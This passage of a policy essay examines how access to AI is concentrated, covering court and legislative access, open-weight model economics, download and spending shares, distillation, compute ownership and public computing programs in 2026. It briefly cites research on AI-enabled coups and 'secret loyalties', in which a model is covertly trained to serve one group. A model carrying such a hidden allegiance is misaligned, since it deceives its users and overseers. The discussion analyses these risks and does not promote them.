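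### Access for courts, legislatures and auditors

Giving AI to an institution that can overrule others adds very few users compared with giving it to the public, but those users may already have the legal authority to constrain a company or a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could seize power if it alone had access to the most capable AI. Among other safeguards, the paper recommends sharing those capabilities with several independent groups so that they can check one another.

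Suppose a ministry gives a parliamentary committee 200,000 pages of contracts a week before a hearing. The committee's six staff members can't read them all, but AI could find the payments that don't match and help write the questions. AI would be of little help, though, to a committee or auditor with no legal right to see the records.

So far, the executive branch has received most of the special access. After the June order, Anthropic promised government partners early access to its most capable models, along with staff and compute for joint research. The agencies it named as partners in that work all belong to the executive branch. These agencies have good reasons to test dangerous models, but courts and legislatures exist partly to restrain them. The June order also removed Fable from any court or legislative office that was using it, and the executive had approved the organizations that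 got Mythos back first.

The provider's continuing control can protect the public. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a provider could also cut off customers who were plotting a coup. But the same control is a problem when a court relies on a provider's model to read the evidence in a case against that provider. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes the danger of secret loyalties, where someone secretly trains a model to serve them. A court could guard against both dangers by comparing answers from several companies' models and keeping one model on its own machines, even if that one was somewhat less capable.

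## Releasing model weights

A court that wants its own copy of a model needs one with open weights. After downloading the weights, it can run the model without sending anything to the developer, train it further on the court's own documents and keep it indefinitely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models are closed, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

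Adapting a finished model takes far less compute than making one. Developers usually do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on new examples, such as a court's past judgments. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. They take up 1,632 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, but only 408 at half a byte each. Quantization usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it helps explain how the model can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, as Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15*.

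### What a downloaded model doesn't provide

Running a large model for only a few users is expensive, even for an organization that has its own copy of the weights. To produce each token, the chips have to read the weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. Suppose a suitable machine rents for $20 an hour. A single user who gets 50 tokens a second receives 180,000 tokens an hour, at $111 per million. If 200 people share the machine and each gets 25 tokens a second, they receive 18 million an hour in total, at $1.11 per million. A hosting company with customers around the clock can keep its machines that busy, but a law firm with ten users can't.

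The law firm therefore has a good reason to rent the open model from a host, even though the host can read its prompts and close its account. The firm is still better off than a customer of a closed model, because several companies can host the same weights and it can switch hosts without changing models.

Training a successor model takes much more than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

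Successors matter because customers replace models quickly. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many models. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Customers left the old models for better or cheaper ones, even though the old ones still worked.

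### Who makes the models people download

Hugging Face is the main place where developers publish open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to trace who supplied the models. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the study draws on company logs that outsiders can't see.

Because raw download counts are misleading, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped any model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 percent of all downloads. Some software still inflates the counts for old models by downloading them automatically. For example, a popular program for running language models downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change, though hardly anyone uses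 that model. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This filter removes a lot of noise, but it also excludes downloads by people who still use older models.

Before late 2022, a few American companies dominated model downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40 and 60 percent, and the hundred largest developers accounted for over 90 percent. In 2021, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index was roughly 3,000 or more for both developers and countries, well into the highly concentrated range.

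Downloads then became much less concentrated. After Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people who could never have trained an image generator made adapters that gave the model a particular artistic style. Developers outside the top twenty increased their share of downloads from 20 percent to more than half. Longpre and colleagues also hired annotators to study 2,875 of the most popular models. Among these, companies' share of downloads fell from 69 percent in the years up to 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 percent.

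This is good evidence that open weights spread development, but much weaker evidence that the American companies lost power, because the study covers only open models. OpenAI published the weights of early models such as GPT-2 but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, so its share of downloads could shrink while ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users.

In 2025 concentration began to rise again. Among models created in the last year of the study, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had about 14 percent of downloads. Chinese developers had 17.1 percent and American developers 15.8 percent, the first time China had led. Longpre and colleagues see signs of recentralization and suggest that the market moves in cycles, in which a new technology disperses power and the leaders of the next one concentrate it again. Five years is a short period for identifying a cycle. Concentration was also still low.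 The shares listed for the ten largest developers imply a concentration index of only about 500, though crediting adapted models to the companies that made the originals would probably raise it.

The largest single developer on that list, with 16.4 percent, is the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. It repackages other developers' models in convenient formats rather than training its own from scratch. Together with two similar groups, it accounts for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers because they influence which models ordinary users can run. But they are easier to replace than cloud providers, whose data centers are expensive to copy, because anyone with the original weights and some skill can repackage a model. The intermediaries therefore have less power than their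 share suggests. Hugging Face itself would be harder to replace, and the study couldn't measure its share of the market because all the downloads came from its site.

The models have also become less open, which has made it harder for their growing number of users to find out how to build their own. In 2022, 79 percent of downloads were of models whose developers disclosed training data that others could obtain. By 2025 their share had fallen to 39 percent, and models with undisclosed data had overtaken them in downloads for the first time.

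The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads were still of models small enough to run on a laptop, while a minority of users with much more powerful machines downloaded the largest ones.

### Downloads, tokens and money

One download can lead to much more use than another. A student might try a model once and forget it, while a hosting company can download it once and serve a million customers. Longpre and colleagues call downloads at best a proxy for use, suited to showing trends. Tokens measure use more directly, and spending measures what customers were willing to pay for it.

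The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared open and closed models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that closed models processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens and brought in nearly 96 percent of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. That estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which may be the main reason so many customers stayed with closed models.

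OpenRouter handled only about 1 percent of the world's spending on running models. Nagle notes that it attracts people who like to switch between models, so its data may overstate the popularity of open models. But the data also leave out every company that runs an open model on its own machines.

Open models have since become much more widely used on OpenRouter. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies made seven of those eight. Much of this use goes to cheap models. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculates that in one week of that month, six models accounted for 80 percent of OpenRouter's volume at an average price of 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

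Vercel's gateway shows the gap between volume and money month by month.

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The figures up to June come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), those for July from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and those for August from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Kitson gives 13 percent for April, perhaps because Vercel revises earlier months. The August shares imply that a token from an open model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. By October, open models' share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online (2026).

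Vercel's numbers have their own biases. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, which ignores discounts. It counts as open only four Chinese developers that serve their own models through its gateway (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI), which leaves out open models hosted by other companies. The customers counted as using open models are therefore using a service run by the model's maker, so they get the low price but not the independence of having their own copy.

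Customers can switch models on the gateway by changing one line of code, yet 64 percent of their August spending went to Anthropic. Lock-in can't explain much of that, so they presumably thought its models were worth the money. Anthropic's large share there is therefore weak evidence of power, although businesses tied to one provider may be less likely to use a gateway.

Nobody has a good measure of the whole market for open models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and relies mainly on figures that hosting startups publish. One of them, Fireworks, said in autumn 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers using customized models, over twice as many as in the summer. Lambert expects Fireworks's daily total to be well above 100 trillion. A year earlier, the gateway OpenRouter was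 handling about 1 trillion tokens a day (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), so gateway data probably leaves out most open-model use. Amazon and Microsoft also host open models, but Lambert has not seen them publish separate figures for those models.

### Do free models lower the price of closed ones?

The average price American businesses paid for AI fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending (cited in Fortune, 2026). Patience thinks open models can set the price without winning much of the market.

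The Vercel data support a narrower claim, that customers saved money by moving to cheaper models while developers left their prices mostly unchanged. The average price on the gateway fell 13.6 percent in July, but it would have stayed about the same if customers had used the same mix of models as in June. Prices for leading closed models had risen by about 12 percent in June. In September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days the new model accounted for a third of customers' spending on OpenAI's models.

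Free models therefore seem to limit what anyone can charge for routine work, such as summarizing emails, but to affect the price of the most capable models less. Astra might have cost even more without free models, but we can't tell from these figures. Amodei has an incentive to play down the competition, yet he agrees that open models strengthen it "at least for some use cases".

### How far open models trail closed ones

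Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. It used data from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

If the best open model can handle a task that takes seven hours, the best closed model can handle one that takes about twelve. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four months on average. Nagle and Yue found that open models usually matched a new closed model's benchmark scores within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

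How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. In September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led a ranking in which developers judge website code without knowing which model wrote it. In expert-graded professional work, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, so graders would prefer its answer about 63 percent of the time. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the best existing models than these comparisons show.

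The lag may be so short partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance. If it does explain much of that performance, the lag could lengthen once closed developers get better at detecting fraudulent accounts. Open models could still offer older abilities cheaply, but they would be unlikely to overtake the models they learned from.

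Besides the lag, practical problems keep companies from switching to open models. A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with many using both. But open models reached production, where customers or staff use them, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 percent of respondents complained that open models weren't good enough. More mentioned the cost of compute (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent) or the difficulty of deployment (23 percent).

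Mozilla blames a lack of good tools for people giving up on open models, and its survey supports this explanation. Compute was the most common complaint overall, but people who had given up on open models were no more likely than current users to mention cost, and more likely to mention problems with running the models. Closed providers run the models for their customers and often supply the security certifications that hospitals and banks require. These are complementary assets, like the servicing that hospitals wanted from EMI, and publishing weights doesn't supply them.

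### Why companies give models away

Hosting companies gain most directly, since they can sell access to models that cost them nothing to develop. Cloud companies can do the same, and chipmakers sell to both. In July 2026 these companies were prominent supporters of the letter defending open weights. Microsoft organized it, and Nvidia and Amazon signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories (Scott, 2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the text of the letter, warns that relying on closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". This worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to chips and cloud computing, which Nvidia and Microsoft sell.

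Nvidia also releases its own open models, the Nemotron series. Its motive is the easiest to understand, because anyone who runs a free model needs chips. The motive also seems fairly likely to last, because better free models create more demand for chips. Nvidia therefore has little reason to close its models as they improve, unless they start to take business from the closed developers that are among its best customers.

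Meta's policy has changed twice in a year. After years of publishing Llama's weights, it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. In October it released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable open model from an American company. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business through which to sell Muse Wonder. Meta published its second-best model and kept its best one closed, which fits Habibi's suggestion that companies become less willing to publish as they approach the frontier.

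Chinese developers release model weights for several reasons. Ball, in a July post that onusoz (2026) reproduces, thinks some of them believe in openness, but also that they are behind and know few people would pay for a second-rate closed model from China. They also lack the compute to serve many customers themselves, partly because the United States restricts chip exports. Moonshot's decision to pause subscriptions after launching K3 supports this last explanation. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses few sales by letting others host it.

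These reasons could weaken if the companies catch up or obtain more chips. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, finds that Alibaba increasingly offers its models only through its own service, while Moonshot and the French company Mistral have added restrictions to their licenses. He compares open models to generic drugs, which limit what makers of branded drugs can charge. He fears that if companies stopped releasing open models, a small group of Western and Chinese companies could raise prices.

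An open developer can raise its prices too, but its customers can switch to another host. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Any host with enough chips could offer the same model for less, which nobody could do for Claude or GPT.

So many open-weight models come from China that its government could also interrupt the supply. In July Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI, but The AI Daily Brief noted reports that the commerce ministry might be considering tighter export controls. The government couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded, but stopping new releases would soon affect customers who replace their models every few weeks.

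### The dispute of July 2026

Ball wrote his post on July 17, the day after Moonshot released K3, and it started an argument about who would pay for AI if the models were free. Ball, who had advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in new ones. He predicted that a world dominated by them might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. OpenAI sells closed models, and many of Ball's opponents sell the compute that open models need. But OpenAI later signed the letter defending open weights.

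Ball accepts that open models help people adopt AI about as quickly as closed ones do, according to cloudmagazin (2026). He is concerned about how quickly the best models improve. In a June essay that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that developers make their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If a developer profited from a model only while it was ahead, the fall from 27 weeks to 13 in the lag that Nagle and Yue report would have cut that profit by about half.

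Developers are still investing and growing. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the second. On Vercel's gateway, spending on closed models rose by about 30 percent in July, even as their share of the total fell. Meta built a new closed model to compete with the leaders. Other evidence supports Ball. Anthropic's growth was down from about 147 percent in the previous quarter, and Ramp found that the largest business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Ramp's chief economist called the new data a "crack in the AI thesis". We can't tell from this evidence how much companies would have invested if every model were closed, but open models haven't made investment collapse.

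Stout replies that Ball can't claim both that the best models are very valuable and that free ones will destroy the incentive to build them. If customers will pay for the best models, free substitutes are little threat, and if they won't, they have judged that the best models aren't worth the price. But Ball's argument is about how long a lead lasts. A lead can be very valuable for three months and still not pay for the training that produced it. *Open-source communism* objects more generally that Ball applies ordinary economic intuitions to open source, which often hasn't followed them.

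Ball's argument is about speed, not the concentration of power. Even if he is right about investment, a developer with less to invest would also find it harder to get far ahead of everyone else, so the effect he fears could make power less concentrated.

Ball's prediction about the state raises a harder problem, because someone has to pay for free models. He says that while he was in government, many supposed opponents of state control lobbied him for a federally funded data center, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models to give away. In Switzerland, a public consortium has already trained an open model on public supercomputers.

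Stout answers that a public good doesn't need a public provider, and gives Linux as an example. Companies pay for Linux because their products depend on it, and the same motive explains much of what Nvidia and Meta do. But Linux improves through many small contributions, while a new model requires a huge sum before anyone can use it. The gateway data offer some better evidence for Stout. More than 90 percent of the growth in open models' share of spending in July came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose latest models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. So customers will pay the maker of a good open model, but open models' 14 percent share of spending in August is still a small base for funding the next generation.

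Stout also doubts that Chinese companies could be giving models away to drive out competitors and raise prices later, since anyone could keep using the free version. This argument would be strong if models stayed in use as long as operating systems, but when customers move to new models within weeks, a company can release the weights of one generation, win users and keep the next generation closed.

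In the same dispute, the machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch made a different argument, that profit moves to the owners of compute. The theory of complements predicts this, but so far free models don't account for most of the money that has moved. Closed developers still received 86 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway in August. The owners of compute benefit from closed models too, because closed developers pass much of their revenue on to them. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, so about 89 cents of every dollar of revenue went to costs, including a great deal of compute.

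Companies that host free models don't all do equally well. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips and rents them out, lost 15.5 percent of its market value on October 14, when investors began to expect higher interest rates, and another 8 percent the next day. Microsoft, which can afford to design its own chips, announced one that month to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. If hosts compete until they earn almost nothing, the profit from free models will go to whichever suppliers the hosts can't do without.

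## Access to computing power and training data

Five American companies own most of the chips that AI developers and hosts need. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. By then chipmakers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

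Google owned about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself, and Meta owned about a tenth. Even if the other three companies were equal in size, the concentration index for ownership would be at least 1,150. That could still be below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, but the index understates how hard compute is to get. Training a large model requires tens of thousands of linked chips at the same time, and few owners can offer that many.

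### Owning, renting and borrowing chips

The companies that use the most compute often don't own it. The table combines estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership details from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
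| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These are rough figures. DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

A developer that owns its chips still depends on chipmakers and on governments that control exports to get more, but neither can easily take away the chips it already has. A developer that rents chips can lose access to them when the contract ends. Anthropic rents from Google, which sells the competing Gemini models. In 2026 it also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the entire Colossus 1 data center and part of another, both from xAI, which makes the competing Grok models. Anthropic has some protection because Google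 and xAI would lose this income if they stopped renting to it.

People who rely on donated computing time have the least protection against losing access. Nvidia lends some American researchers at least four of its servers for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). Researchers who need the servers for longer cannot demand an extension.

Smaller renters also compete with the largest labs for AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting these chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies began with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled the amount they used every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80 percent within five years.

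### Countries with and without AI data centers

Most countries have no large AI data center to rent from. In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied the data centers of nine leading cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 sites with AI chips in 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

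Hawkins and colleagues also examine who owns the data centers and who makes their chips. The European Union had 27 of the 132 sites, but The Decoder reports that European companies ran only six sites worldwide, compared with 87 for American companies and 39 for Chinese ones. The survey excludes private data centers and smaller local clouds, and it counts all sites equally regardless of size. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025.

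A data center in one country may be subject to another government's orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. A US government order to those companies could affect machines in other countries, much as the June 2026 order cut off Fable's users in Kenya and Canada.

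### How much compute a frontier model takes

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the amount, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN points out that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A commenter there adds that the largest models, such as Fable, may have taken more.

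An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. A rich university or a small country could raise that much. But all the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in under three days. The labs use most of their compute for other things, mainly serving customers and testing ideas. Even within research, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Someone who paid for one run of that size would still lack the results of those experiments.

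### Public computing programs

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models that they couldn't afford themselves. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and is now making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* says the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators and had a total capacity of about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If that figure refers to the same precision as above, NAIRR has the power of about 3,800 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its capacity and doing nothing else, the entire network would need

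10²⁶ / (0.4 × 3.77 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400) ≈ 767 days

to train one frontier model. NAIRR's users mostly want something else. They have used it to predict the structure of proteins, track epidemics and develop materials for energy, all of which is worth doing whether or not it makes anyone less dependent on an AI company.

New funding won't change this comparison much. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF will pay $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR. The award doesn't cover research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF is spending another $100 million on regional AI hubs. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about 500 times the cost of the hubs.

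The European Union's plans are closer to the frontier. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. It also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, one gigafactory could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29 days.

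A public body could then train a model on the scale of most of the 2026 Claude models, provided it gave one project the whole site for a month. But public programs usually divide their machines among hundreds of applicants, for good reasons.

India subsidizes the rental of chips owned by private companies. By 2025 its national AI program offered more than 38,000 of them at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. California is still planning a public cloud called CalCompute. A 2025 law set up a group to design it and report by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to fund its construction.

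### Apertus, a model trained on public machines

Switzerland has used public compute to make a fully open model, Apertus. Two federal universities (EPFL and ETH Zurich) and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

Training the larger version took about six million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it took

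6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a sixteenth of 10²⁶. On the developers' average of general language tests it scored 67.5 percent, level with Meta's Llama 3.1 at a similar size (67.3) and behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (69.8). It was weaker at mathematics and coding, and both of those competitors had come out a year earlier.

The developers of Apertus used only public data and removed text from websites that had since opted out of AI training. The model therefore doesn't depend on a private data collection that its owner could withdraw, but it still depends on Nvidia, which made the chips in Alps, the supercomputer used to train it.

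### Training on many owners' machines

People who can't afford a data center can try to combine the chips they have, but communication between the chips is slow. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. If several offices train a model with 10 billion weights and send two bytes per weight, each exchange is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time.

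DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. With this method, the offices would compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and wait only about 3 percent of the time. In the researchers' tests on small models, it worked about as well as ordinary training.

In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that strangers contributed over the internet. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 210 times larger. The contributors needed servers full of data-center chips, which few people own.

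Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap would close in about five years, but the networks that conduct these runs would have to keep recruiting many more owners of advanced chips, who can usually earn good money by renting them out instead.

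No single owner can stop a training run distributed across many owners' computers, which is an advantage over renting from a cloud company. Whoever coordinates the run may still choose the data and the design. Large companies can also use distributed training, as Google did when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centers.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation from a stronger model takes by far the least computing power of these approaches. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere collected 1,000 hard questions, with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model, and used them to fine-tune one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes ten million times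 as many.

The comparison is unfair to the frontier labs, because Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the Qwen model. Google had also paid to develop the model that supplied the answers.

DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one by trial and error on problems and the other on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The copy trained on R1's answers solved 73 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the other copy. At least in mathematics, small developers can therefore gain more from a stronger model's answers than from repeating its training methods on a smaller scale.

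Distillation requires someone to build a stronger model first. If that model is closed, its owner can hide its reasoning or ban accounts that collect its answers, and outsiders can't distill the models that labs keep for internal use. An open model is a safer source. DeepSeek-R1's license, for example, explicitly allows distillation, and DeepSeek can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Even so, developers who rely on distillation have to wait for someone to release a stronger model, so they have little influence over what the best models can do or when they appear.

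### Do better algorithms level the field?

Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If other developers can use the same improvements, the barrier to training falls. If published methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, then after about two and a half years a training run the size of Apertus's would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Frontier models would have improved further by then, but this model would still be good enough for many users.

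Better training data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They found that newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Anyone could have had these gains, because all the materials were public. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a large run, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. If they are similar, developers who publish weights but keep their data secret are withholding the more useful part.

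Other improvements favor whoever has the most compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient. A university that tested the technique on a small model might reasonably conclude that it was hardly worth using.

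Researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With equally good staff, a lab with 100 times the compute of another would progress about eight times as fast (100^0.45). The exponents are assumptions, and the model ignores what the smaller lab can learn from published work. This omission matters a great deal because algorithmic progress helps outsiders when discoveries spread quickly, but helps labs with more compute when they can keep their discoveries secret. AI systems that do research would strengthen the second effect, since a lab with more compute could run more of them.

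Cheaper training also poses a safety risk, because it would help developers escape regulators' control as well as incumbents'. backslashN worries that it undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might need only a small cluster.

### Who controls public compute

A government that owns its computers doesn't need a cloud company's permission to use them, but it usually buys the chips from an incumbent chipmaker. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that hosts one of the EU's AI factories, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In the earlier worked example, competition among compute owners brought prices down to cost. Public compute can add such a competitor, but it also gives the chipmaker another large customer.

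NAIRR depends on incumbents more directly, because companies donate part of what it offers. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100 chips. That would cover about a seventieth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Companies may donate out of generosity, and may also hope that students who learn on their machines will become customers. A scientist whose work embarrassed a donor could not count on that company to donate again. NSF could reduce this problem by buying the computing time itself and letting scientists who are independent of the companies award it.

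Public ownership can also concentrate power in the state. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that investment in national AI projects is heavily concentrated in the Middle East and East Asia. Several governments in those regions face no competitive elections, so their citizens may come to depend more on rulers they can't remove, even as they depend less on American companies. Even in a democracy, a ministry that decides who gets scarce chips could favor its friends. Published criteria, independent judges, a right of appeal and a second place to apply for chips would help.

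### Aiming for independence instead of parity

Most countries may be unable to match the frontier labs' computing power, since OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a country that caught up one year would be far behind the next. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, finds several suppliers and makes it easy to switch between them. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*, which aims to make dependence "reversible", argues that countries also need a small amount of hard capacity, above all shared compute, because the owners of the compute can ignore rules that a country lacks the capacity to enforce.

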